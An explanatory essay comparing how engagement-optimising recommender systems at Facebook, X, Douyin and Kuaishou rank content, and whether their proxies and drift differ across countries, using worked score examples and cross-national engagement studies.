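# Do engagement-optimising recommenders drift toward the same proxies in every country? The cross-cultural evidence

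## What a proxy is and what would make it the same in two countries

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and the Chinese video app Kuaishou all use one to fill their main feeds. An engagement-optimising recommender ranks items mainly by how likely each user is to click, watch, react, comment or share. Critics say such systems favour posts that attract reactions but do little for the people who see them, such as attacks on a rival party, misleading headlines and recycled videos.

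Most of the research behind that charge comes from a handful of countries. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms and found that they focus heavily on the United States, Western Europe and English-language content. The results can't be assumed to hold in Indonesia or Nigeria. Yet a company that changes its ranking formula worldwide assumes that the formula fails in the same way everywhere. Testing that assumption requires a careful definition of "the same way", because two countries can share a formula but have different feeds, or have similar feeds for different reasons.

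### How a feed gets its order

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Facebook's Mosseri (2018) named four elements of ranking: inventory, signals, predictions and a relevancy score. The inventory is the pool of posts that can be ranked. Here it can be treated as the pool for a given country or language, since few people read posts in a language they do not know. Signals are data about the user, the post and its author. Facebook uses thousands of them, according to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, including the user's chosen app language and the location of their device. More than a hundred models use these signals to predict what the user would do with the post.

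The last step turns many predictions into one number. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) gives the formula: take the predicted probability of each action, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. Actions that signal annoyance, such as asking to see less of something, count against the post. In general form:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

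Twitter published its own version in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a first for a major social media platform. The company, since renamed X, still documents the same weighted sum (X, 2026), now taken over fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

Suppose a recommender gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 20. (Facebook has also weighted comments and reshares well above likes.) In one country, market A, it must rank two posts for a typical user. The first is a hostile political post, with a 0.05 probability of a like, 0.03 of a comment and 0.01 of a reshare. It scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.55. The second is a festival greeting, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.005 and 0.01, which scores 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.37. The system ranks the hostile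 post first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the greeting.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that most large systems estimate these probabilities from how similar users responded to similar posts. Past behaviour counts most, while language and geography matter mainly for new users, about whom the system has little other data. A single model will therefore produce different probabilities for Brazilians and Koreans if they behave differently, without engineers having to specify either group's tastes.

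The system then repeatedly shows the top-scoring posts, records what users do and trains on that record. Meta can retrain Instagram's Explore models every hour.

The formula simplifies how real systems work. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. It confirms that the core is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but adds that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms. Some newer systems may not use a hand-weighted sum. In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's engineers describe training theirs by reinforcement learning to raise a single preference score, though they still judged the result by user behaviour, measured as watch time, video views and time spent in the app.

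### Proxy and drift

A proxy is a measurable signal, such as watch time, that stands in for what someone wants, such as value to the user. Narayanan explains that platforms need proxies because a program has to choose a post for each person in a fraction of a second. A company may want people to come back next month, see advertisements and perhaps learn something, but those goals don't help the program choose, so platforms use engagement, which they can measure immediately for every post.

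Platform companies acknowledge that the substitute is inexact. Meta's engineers call the Explore score an "approximation" of value, and the company says in its account of Facebook ranking that no single prediction is a perfect gauge. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes clicks and likes as noisy, sparse and insufficient for judging whether a recommendation gives people a reason to return.

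Meta has estimated the gap for one product, Facebook Reels. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes moving beyond likes and watch time by asking viewers directly about the videos they see. According to Meta's figures, reported by Social Media Today, the older system achieved 48.3% alignment with users' true interests, and the survey-trained one more than 70%. But a survey answer is a proxy too. It records whether a video matched someone's interests, which is different from whether the video did them any good. Survey answers are also hard to predict. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers people give.

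A sum computed separately for each post also cannot represent a preference about the feed as a whole, which is one reason platforms add diversity rules afterwards. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should put first, and they judged feeds as wholes, weighing balance and variety.

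A proxy can also look sound after a month but fail over two years. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that demote content such as clickbait. After a month the group was slightly more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. Companies commonly decide whether to launch a change from tests lasting one or two weeks, so they could easily miss this kind of error.

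A feed drifts when, over repeated training and use, it moves toward items that score well on the proxy but not on what the proxy stands for. This can happen through three mechanisms, which may not be equally strong in every country.

Even if nothing else changes, a recommender that learns which posts draw comments will select more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values. The study compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the person follows and one selected by the algorithm. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. That fits the idea of drift well, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of including accounts the user doesn't follow.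 Posts from those accounts might clash with the user's values more often under any ranking.

**Creators adapt.** If the system in market A shows the hostile post to 10,000 people and the greeting to 1,000, then at the probabilities above the hostile post gets 300 comments and the greeting 5. The hostile post's author sees sixty times as many comments, although each viewer is only six times as likely to comment, and other authors can see the count too. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) uses a mathematical model in which creators compete for engagement and can spend effort on quality, on tricks, or on both. Engagement ranking rewards both, so in equilibrium the better content also contains more tricks, a pattern the study confirms on Twitter data. Under some conditions, users end up worse off than they would with random recommendations. This result shows what can happen, and it depends on costs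 that could well differ between countries. Facebook's scores even include a prediction of whether a user's interaction will encourage a page's administrator to post more content that the user values.

**Users' habits change.** In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For people already on the algorithm, switching it off made no detectable difference to whom they followed. They conclude that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm after it is switched off. The experiment shows that a feed can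 have a lasting effect on whom its users follow, which is one of its own inputs, but it covers only one country and does not establish that those accounts are of low value to the people who follow them.

That last result complicates a standard way of measuring what ranking does. Researchers compare a ranked feed with a baseline feed that isn't ranked for engagement, usually a chronological or random one. Amplification is the extra exposure that content gets in the ranked feed. If years of ranking have already shaped whom people follow and what creators post, a chronological feed contains some of the drift too, and the comparison will understate it. The understatement would be larger in a country where the algorithmic feed has run longer.

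### Three places to look for sameness

The example also includes market B, where the same company runs the same formula with the same weights. People there comment on and share hostile political posts less than people in market A do, and they forward festival greetings to relatives in large numbers. In both markets, the pool also contains a third post, a notice that the local clinic has changed its opening hours.

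| Market | Post | P(like), weight 1 | P(comment), weight 10 | P(reshare), weight 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hostile political post | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| A | Festival greeting | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| A | Clinic notice | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| B | Hostile political post | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| B | Festival greeting | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
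| B | Clinic notice | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The two markets are identical at the signal level, which concerns what the system predicts and how much each prediction counts. They differ at the content level, which concerns what kind of post ranks first, because the hostile post ranks first in A and the greeting ranks first in B. The table doesn't show whether they differ at the outcome level, which concerns what happens to users, such as whether users come to dislike their political opponents more or feel that their time was well spent.

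Scores alone cannot show whether both markets have drifted, because drift is a gap between the proxy and the thing it represents, which has to be measured separately. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of people in each country thought the clinic notice was worth their time, but only 30% thought the same of the post that came first in their feed. Then both feeds have drifted away from the same useful item, toward different replacements. An observer who equates drift with political hostility would miss the drift in B.

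The difference in content matters for anyone trying to repair the system. In market A, the hostile post leads only because comments carry so much weight. It ties with the greeting on reshares and trails it on likes, so it wins only when the comment weight is above 2.8. Cutting that weight from 10 to 2 in both markets puts the greeting ahead in A, by 0.33 to 0.31, but leaves the order in B unchanged. B's hostile post does not beat the greeting on any of the three actions, so no choice of positive weights would put it ahead. The clinic notice stays last in both countries.

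The same signal can mean different things. A comment under a hostile post is probably part of a quarrel, while a comment under a greeting may just return the good wishes, but the system counts both as comments. Meta also acknowledges that for some people a like is a strong sign that they valued a post, while others never use the button and reveal more by how long they spend reading. If such habits differ between countries, two identical formulas measure different things.

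The outcome level is the hardest to compare. The workshop participants agreed that ranking changes can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift broad measures like well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. If studies in two countries both find no measurable effect, the countries might be alike, or the studies might be too small to detect a difference.

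### Competing explanations and what each predicts

Four things in this example could differ between countries. The company sets the weights and the safeguards, meaning the classifiers, human moderators and demotion rules that limit harmful content. Users' behaviour determines the probabilities, and creators supply most of the inventory. The main explanations for why feeds are similar or different vary in which of these factors they identify as the cause.

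The case for common human responses starts from the data platforms collect. Narayanan argues that watching, pausing and swiping mostly record fast, automatic reactions (which psychologists call System 1) rather than deliberate judgement. If anger and curiosity work in much the same way in everyone, the probabilities for a given kind of post should be close from one country to the next, and the same kinds of post should rank highest wherever the weights match. In the table, a hostile post in B should then have a comment probability near 0.03. Repeatedly finding a value of 0.01 for comparable posts would count against this explanation.

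Whether recommenders favour the same kind of post in two countries depends on how broadly each kind is defined. Attacks on a governing party in one country and on a religious minority in another are the same kind if both count as out-group hostility, but different kinds if posts are sorted by target or theme. Researchers could make any two countries look alike or different by widening or narrowing the categories, so they need to fix the categories before looking at the results for the comparison to be meaningful.

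If the explanation is cultural, different kinds of posts do best in each country because people respond differently to comparable posts. That difference in response should remain when researchers hold the available content constant, for example by showing matched posts to people in both countries and counting reactions per view.

Differences in inventory can produce the same appearance without any difference in taste. Urman and colleagues note in their introduction that even an algorithm that works the same way everywhere will give different results, because the pool it selects from varies by country and language. When the festival in market B ends, the greetings disappear from the pool and the hostile post, still at 0.23, moves to the top, ahead of the clinic notice at 0.08. Studies done during the festival and a month later would reach opposite conclusions about the country's culture, even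 though no one in B had changed their mind.

Posts also cross between national pools. X says it searches a global corpus for posts from accounts a user does not follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis of popular pages and groups aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users. People outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, and their main tactic was to repost other people's material that had already earned high engagement. Inventory can therefore converge because creators copy successful posts, even when their audiences differ.

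The last possible explanation is unequal safeguards. The engagement predictions may favour the same content everywhere, but the company suppresses it more effectively in some languages than in others, so a single problem looks like different problems in different countries. If so, the difference between countries should shrink once researchers account for demotion and removal. These explanations can all be partly true. Hostility might draw comments everywhere, while whether greetings do depends on local custom, so a good study would estimate how much each factor contributes.

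### How safeguards distort a comparison of feeds

Now suppose the company adds a safeguard in market A. A classifier recognises the hostile post, and a demotion rule halves its score from 0.55 to 0.275. The greeting, at 0.37, moves to the top, where it already was in market B. A's users are as likely as before to comment on the hostile post, and if the classifier fails for a day, that post will return to first place in A, while the greeting will stay first in B. Someone who compares only the two feeds will see the same top post in both and wrongly conclude that the two audiences want the same thing.

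It is just as easy to make the opposite error and infer a cultural difference from a comparison of feeds when none exists. If people in a market C reacted exactly as they do in A but spoke a language for which the company has no working classifier, the hostile post would lead the feed in C instead of the greeting that leads in A.

Measuring engagement instead of position does not automatically solve the problem. In A, a hostile post now needs a score above 0.74 before demotion to rank above the greeting, while in C a score above 0.37 is enough. The hostile posts that reach the top in A are therefore unusually provocative. A researcher who collects only top-ranked posts will find that hostile posts get more engagement per view in A than in C, and may conclude that A has the angrier public. Cunningham and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the posts users see on a platform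 that ranks by both engagement and quality give a misleading picture of how the two are related.

In 2020, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Those users saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, up by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The change removed both the engagement predictions and the quality terms that had pushed unreliable sources down, so the result doesn't show that engagement ranking itself favours reliable sources. In a country where the quality terms worked poorly, the same experiment could have the opposite result even if people there liked to click on the same things.

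Small differences in how much a platform demotes a post can have large effects on its reach. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% reduction in the chance that users saw a post barely affected how far it spread, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. A classifier that is only somewhat weaker in one language could therefore produce a very different feed in a country where that language is spoken.

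Outsiders rarely see where the demotion happens. On Instagram Explore it can come after scoring, and X removes violent content and spam after it has selected the top posts. On Facebook, predictions that a post is problematic are one of the inputs to the final ordering. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* says that the company removes or lowers content it predicts to be objectionable, but it doesn't give a post's score before and after. For market A, those scores would be 0.55 and 0.275. Without the earlier score, a researcher has to estimate it by measuring reactions to posts shown at random or by finding a period when the safeguard was off.

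## Comparing what the systems are trained to predict

Outsiders can learn more about what a recommender predicts than about what it demotes. Meta and Douyin publish lists of behaviours that their systems track or predict, X has released working weights, and leaked documents contain weights that Facebook used from 2017 to 2020. Signals are therefore the easiest of the three levels to compare, although the lists often omit weights, and weights go out of date quickly.

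### Facebook's points for interaction

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company responded with Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a points total for the interactions a post prompts, and from early 2018 it ranked the News Feed to raise that total. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) gives the fullest list of the original points, taken from internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, an event RSVP 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Significant meant at least five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same scale but puts the RSVP at 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close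 the two people were (0.5 for members of the same group, 0.3 for strangers), so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9.

Facebook chose these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. The points therefore reflected both what people said they valued and what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the document mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments, and the resulting scale gave long comments the same points whether they were insults or condolences.

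The formula did not suit every market. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a different balance of MSI and video. So one company's signals can differ between countries. But Facebook noticed the problem in India because fewer people were using the app, a measure that would not have revealed a country where MSI kept people active while serving them badly.

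In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the leaked documents to trace how Facebook weighted the angry reaction. In 2017 Facebook counted every reaction emoji as five likes, and in 2018 it cut that to four. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different emotions different values, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it lowered all reactions to 1.5 and then, in September, set angry to zero and raised love and sad to 2. Metz quotes a July planning document in which staff compared values of zero and 0.5 for angry, partly by asking which would be "more externally defendable".

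After the change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give these results for Facebook as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether every country benefited equally. The angry reaction was also rare, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would total only about 3% of the points from likes. The reaction presumably had an effect because it was concentrated on a small set of posts.

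Some weights had little to do with users' preferences. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so it let the weight on live posts go as high as 600. It lowered the cap to 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### What Facebook and X predict now

By early 2019 Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Meta publishes no current weights, but it does publish lists of predictions, last updated in June 2026. For posts from friends and followed Pages, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the chances that a user will scroll past, open a post full screen, or follow a link to another site and stay there. For suggested posts, the list in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes viewing time, likes, shares, private shares and screenshots. For short videos, *Facebook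 Reels AI system* lists watch time, completion, likes, skips, hides and requests to see less.

Many of these predictions are about how long someone looks, whereas MSI rewarded visible exchanges between people. But each list includes only some of the significant predictions and omits their weights, so the lists don't show how far Facebook has moved from comments toward viewing time.

Reels also has a stated counterweight to engagement, the survey-trained score that gives a modest boost to videos a user is likely to call a good match for their interests. Meta reports that the new method raised precision from 48.3% to 63.2% and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Social Media Today reported a jump from 48.3% to more than 70%, which seems to compare the old method's precision with the new one's accuracy and so exaggerates the gain. Because the score's inputs include the main model's predictions of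 what users will do, it partly reweights the same engagement signals. In a test on more than 10 million users, it raised total engagement by 5.2% and also raised survey ratings, so the test doesn't show what Meta would do if the two conflicted.

X has published much more. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen actions that X's model predicted in the January 2026 release. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) reports that X added a file with its working weights on 13 August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

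Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, and according to the code, the weights also compensate for how common each action is. A rare action needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. Likes have a weight of 0.5 and reports a weight of −234, so a 20% chance that the viewer will like a post adds 0.1 to its score, and a 0.1% chance that they will report it subtracts 0.234. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

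The weights also change from month to month. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the releases, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by early December 2026. He puts "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. That penalty grew by 29%, but it fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

X now predicts how long a user will view a post, which Twitter did not seem to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute found no sign in the 2023 code that Twitter predicted whether a user would pause on a post. It welcomed this because ranking by such involuntary reactions promotes posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. X's August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004.

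### What Douyin and Kuaishou disclose

Douyin is the Chinese version of TikTok and has more than 600 million daily users. On 30 March 2025, after a government campaign against the misuse of algorithms, it opened a website explaining how its feed works. Feng reports in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* that the system tracks likes, follows, shares and watch time to predict what users will prefer. According to the site, the system finds correlations between users' behaviour and features of the content without understanding the content itself.

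TechNode describes two of the models. The first, a two-tower model, finds candidate videos. One network turns data about the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for each video, and the closer the two lists are, the more likely the system is to recommend the video. The second, a Wide & Deep model, combines a part that memorises which features have occurred together in past data with a part that generalises to rare or unseen combinations. With either design, what the feed favours depends on the behaviour the company trains the models to predict and on how it combines the predictions.

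EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025), which is about Douyin despite its title, says that the system estimates the probability of user actions and uses several objectives at once to make recommendations better and more diverse. The platform's governance rules then constrain what it recommends. The disclosure doesn't include the weights on these objectives, so readers can't tell whether the diversity goal reshapes the feed or has too little effect to notice.

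Almost three months before the site opened, Douyin's vice president Li Liang denied that its algorithms contribute to filter bubbles, in which people see only content that matches their existing views. TechNode's report of the denial includes no measurements. The later disclosure doesn't show whether he was right either, because a company could aim for diversity and still narrow what people see. Testing the claim would require comparing the range of videos in users' feeds with the range in a baseline feed.

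Kuaishou's disclosures include a report by its engineers on the single preference score. In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator had Kuaishou, Douyin and the social platform Weibo publish the rationale, objectives and workings of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

| Platform | Main markets | Behaviour predicted or tracked | Known weights | Declared counterweights | Source and date |
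|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, posts from friends and Pages | Worldwide | Scrolling past, opening full screen, following outside links | None current | Mix of post types | Meta, June 2026 |
| Facebook, suggested posts | Worldwide | Viewing time, likes, shares, private shares, screenshots | None current | "Show less" control | Meta, June 2026 |
| Facebook Reels | Worldwide | Watch time, completion, likes, skips, hides | None current | Survey-trained interest score | Meta, June 2026; Meta, January 2026 |
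| X | Worldwide | About sixty, including likes, replies, link copying, viewing time and reports | Like 0.5, reply 5, link copy 20, report −234 | Discounts for repeated authors and similar posts | *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, on August 2026 code |
| Douyin | China | Likes, follows, shares, watch time | None | Quality and diversity goals, governance rules | Feng and EqualOcean, March 2025 |
| Kuaishou | China | One preference score, judged by watch time, views and time in the app | – | – | *OneRec Technical Report*, 2025 |

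The American and Chinese lists overlap heavily. Watch time appears in nearly every row, and likes and shares in most. But the lists cover only four companies and leave out YouTube, TikTok, Xiaohongshu and all services from India, Japan, Korea and Russia, so they aren't enough to establish that the whole industry predicts the same things.

### Why the lists look alike

Much of the similarity between countries exists because one company runs one system in all of them. Merrill and Oremus describe a single Facebook scoring system for nearly every country and more than 100 languages. The same signals in Facebook's Polish and Indian feeds therefore reflect the choices of one set of engineers and are not two independent results. Companies do adjust their systems for some countries. Besides the 11 countries with a different balance of MSI and video, Hagey and Horwitz mention Ethiopia and Myanmar,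 where Facebook was already changing how it rewarded posts likely to spread through chains of reshares. X's August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations.

Firms also borrow from each other, though the evidence mostly concerns controls and methods. Facebook's "show less" button resembles one that TikTok already had, Social Media Today notes, and Pinterest used surveys to improve its recommendations before Meta described doing so on Reels. A 2026 paper from the Chinese company Alibaba describes a two-tower model, like Douyin's, and cites published work on Facebook's search engine for part of its method. None of this shows that one firm copied another's choice of what to predict.

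Separate firms could also arrive at the same signals because they find the same data easy to collect and sell the same thing, users' attention. In a 2022 account of the "show less" button, Meta says that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples. Its Reels surveys collect thousands of answers a day. An engineer training a large model in Beijing or California already has the interactions in the logs, but has to interrupt users to get survey answers. Selling advertising also favours engagement signals. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, and Hagey and Horwitz report that the company saw engagement as an important sign of the business's health.

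If companies copied one another, their systems should share arbitrary details, such as identical thresholds or odd exceptions. Similar costs and revenue would instead lead them to predict broadly the same actions but with different numbers. The public evidence looks more like the second case. Facebook's 2018 scale weighted a long comment at 30 times a like, while X's August weights put a reply at 10 times. This comparison is weak because the scales are eight years apart and X sets its weights partly to offset how rare some actions are. A stronger test would be whether a large subscription-funded feed predicts the same actions.

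### Training one model on many countries

A company can unintentionally make its recommendations more alike across countries by training one model on data from all of them. Suppose it has ten times as much data from market A as from market B, and its model ignores which country a user is in. The model then learns averages close to A's behaviour. The hostile political post, which scored 0.55 in A and 0.23 in B, now scores (10 × 0.55 + 0.23) / 11 = 0.52 in both. The festival greeting scores (10 × 0.37 + 1.05) / 11 = 0.43. The hostile post therefore ranks first in B too, although the greeting scores far higher on B's data alone. Real models also use each person's history, which would correct much of this error, but there is less history to use where data are scarce.

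Alibaba's international shopping business has tested a deliberate form of such borrowing. *Cross-Country Code-Mixing for Generative Recommendation* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used more than a billion interactions with advertisements in six countries. The largest country supplied about ten times as many interactions as the smallest. No user or item appeared in more than one country's records, so the model had no direct link between countries.

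The system first describes each item by a code of four tokens, based on its text and images and on which items people tend to choose together. It trains one model on data from all six countries to predict the code of the next item a user will choose. Then, in a tenth of the training histories, it replaces about a tenth of the items with counterparts from other countries. A counterpart may differ in at most one of the four tokens and must be close in price, audience and popularity, each measured relative to its own market. Finally, the model gives less weight to a substitute that looks implausible given what the user did before.

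The smaller markets gained most. In one of them, the item a user chose next appeared among the model's top 100 suggestions 7.0% more often than with the best rival method, compared with 2.7% more often in the largest country. In a live test on a tenth of the traffic in May 2026, advertising revenue across the six countries rose by 1.77% and orders by 2.64%.

Predictions in a small country may improve because the model has become better at recognising local tastes, so the improvement doesn't mean that users there get the same recommendations as everyone else. In the experiment, matching items by content alone raised the same accuracy measure by about 2.5% in the small country but lowered it by about 1.9% in the largest, compared with the same model without substitution. The researchers write that items that look alike can play very different roles in different markets.

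The result may not carry over to social feeds. A phone case at a similar relative price serves much the same purpose in two countries, but an attack on one country's governing party has no obvious counterpart in another, and most posts lose their interest within days. Language also limits how much a system can borrow from other countries' data. On Mick's reading, X now tests new posts from smaller accounts only on people who read the post's language. People also scroll through posts far more often than they buy products, so a social platform may get enough data from even a small country alone.

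On the other hand, Alibaba's countries had no users or items in common, while posts and follows on a social network cross borders constantly, which gives a shared model more direct links to learn from. Gao and colleagues measured prediction accuracy, orders and advertising revenue, so we can't tell from their results whether shared training spreads drift. To find out, a platform would have to train one model on pooled data and another on local data, run both in the same small country, and compare what people there saw and what they thought of it.

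### What shared signals leave open

Even the same formula can fail differently in different countries. X's weights partly offset how common each action is, but that can vary by country. If a typical post in one country has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, each contributes 0.05 to the score at the August weights. If people in another country reply three times as often but like posts at the same rate, replies contribute 0.15 and likes still 0.05, so the same code ranks mainly by replies. Whether this makes users worse off depends on what the replies contain.

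The same signal can also mean different things in different countries. In 2019 a Facebook employee warned colleagues that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. At the time, the formula gave "haha" the same value as "love", so in Myanmar it could reward a post for attracting ridicule. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman told Metz that people in Myanmar see Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. A formula designed to strengthen ties between friends would be sorting mostly news there, and any harm it did would probably be of a different kind than in a country where people mainly use the feed to keep up with relatives.

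## Comparing which posts earn engagement in each country

The same signals can favour different posts in different countries, so researchers also study the posts themselves. They collect public posts from several countries, sort them by a trait such as hostility, and compare how many likes, comments and shares each kind receives. This evidence is observational, and each platform's ranking and safeguards had already acted on the posts before researchers counted the reactions.

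The largest studies seem to contradict each other, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted. On Twitter, messages to political opponents drew fewer likes than messages to allies. On Facebook, negative news drew fewer reactions and comments than other news. Yet on most large platforms in Europe, accounts that repeatedly post false claims get several times as much engagement per follower as credible accounts.

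### Messages to opponents on Twitter

Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, used all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022. From these they took the interactions of about 140,000 users with 1,837 elected politicians in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

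They worked out each user's side from retweets. People who retweeted similar politicians got similar scores, and in every country the scores had two main peaks. The peaks matched left and right everywhere except Germany, where supporters of the governing parties formed one cluster and most supporters of the Left party and the far-right AfD formed the other. A post counted as in-group if it mentioned someone on its author's side and out-group if it mentioned someone on the other side. Software then estimated how likely a reader was to call each post toxic.

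Out-group posts were more toxic than in-group posts in all nine countries. They also drew fewer likes, although the gap was not statistically significant in Canada. In-group posts by left-wing users drew more likes than their out-group posts in every country, while the same was true for right-wing users in seven, with no significant difference in Canada or France. The most toxic tenth of posts also drew fewer likes than the rest, although the difference was not significant in Germany.

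That result is consistent across seven languages and seems to count against the idea that engagement ranking rewards hostility everywhere. But the comparison covers only posts that mention exactly one other user whose side is known. It leaves out posts that attack a rival party without tagging anyone, and it counts a post that tags an ally to mock the other party as in-group. The study is therefore much better evidence of how people respond to messages sent *to* opponents than of how they respond to messages written *about* opponents for allies.

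The measure of engagement is also narrow, because Falkenberg and colleagues had like counts recorded ten minutes after each post appeared. A post that starts a quarrel may collect replies instead of likes, and X's ranking now gives replies more weight. Many people who see a post are probably the author's followers, who mostly share the author's views and have little reason to like an argument with a stranger. The researchers also could not rule out that Twitter showed toxic posts to fewer people or removed some of them.

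Political messages were also a small part of these users' activity. Depending on the country, between 89% and 96% of their interactions were with accounts that did not engage with politicians at all. A pattern in political messages could therefore be the same in nine countries even if most of the feed differed between them.

### Negative news on Facebook

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied a different trait over a much longer period. They gathered 6.1 million Facebook posts from 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain, published between January 2020 and April 2024. They trained two language models, each about 90% accurate, to label every post as political or not and as negative or not. A post counted as negative if it had a negative tone or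 reported a negative event, such as a fatal accident.

For a typical outlet on a typical day, an estimated 12.6% of posts are negative. Averaged over the six countries, negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts from news organisations, but about the same number of shares. The results differed between countries. In the table below, a ratio of 0.72 means that negative posts got 72% as much engagement as the others.

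| Country | Negative share of political posts | Reactions, ratio | Comments, ratio | Shares, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.4% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| United Kingdom | 11.5% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Poland | 9.8% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| France | 19.3% | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Ireland | 14.3% | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Spain | 22.1% | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

All three American ratios are significantly below 1, as are the British ratios for reactions and comments and the Polish ratio for reactions. The remaining ratios are compatible with no effect. No country shows a clear overall reward for negative news, but a researcher who studied only the United States would find a penalty that is hard to detect in Spain or Ireland.

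Outlets also differed within each of the six countries, with some gaining engagement when they posted negative news and others losing it. Earlier research had often used a single publisher or country, and Talaga and colleagues think this is why some of it found a reward for negativity. One such study, of the American site Upworthy, found that negative words in headlines brought more clicks. Clicks are also a different kind of response, because someone may open a story about a plane crash without wanting to like it. Facebook's public data on these posts didn't include clicks or viewing time.

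The figures make it possible to test whether inventory explains the differences between countries. The share of all engagement that goes to negative posts depends on how common such posts are (q) and on how much engagement each one gets relative to other posts (r):

share = (q × r) / (q × r + 1 − q)

For political news in the United States, q is 0.094 and r, for reactions, is 0.77, so negative posts receive 7.4% of reactions. In Spain, q is 0.221 and r is 0.91, so they receive 20.5%. If American outlets published as much negative political news as Spanish ones and Americans' responses stayed the same, the American share would rise to 18.0%. If American outlets' output stayed the same but Americans responded as Spaniards do, it would rise only to 8.6%. Most of the gap therefore comes from what outlets publish. The uncertainty ranges for r overlap, so the data don't establish that the two audiences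 respond differently to negative political news.

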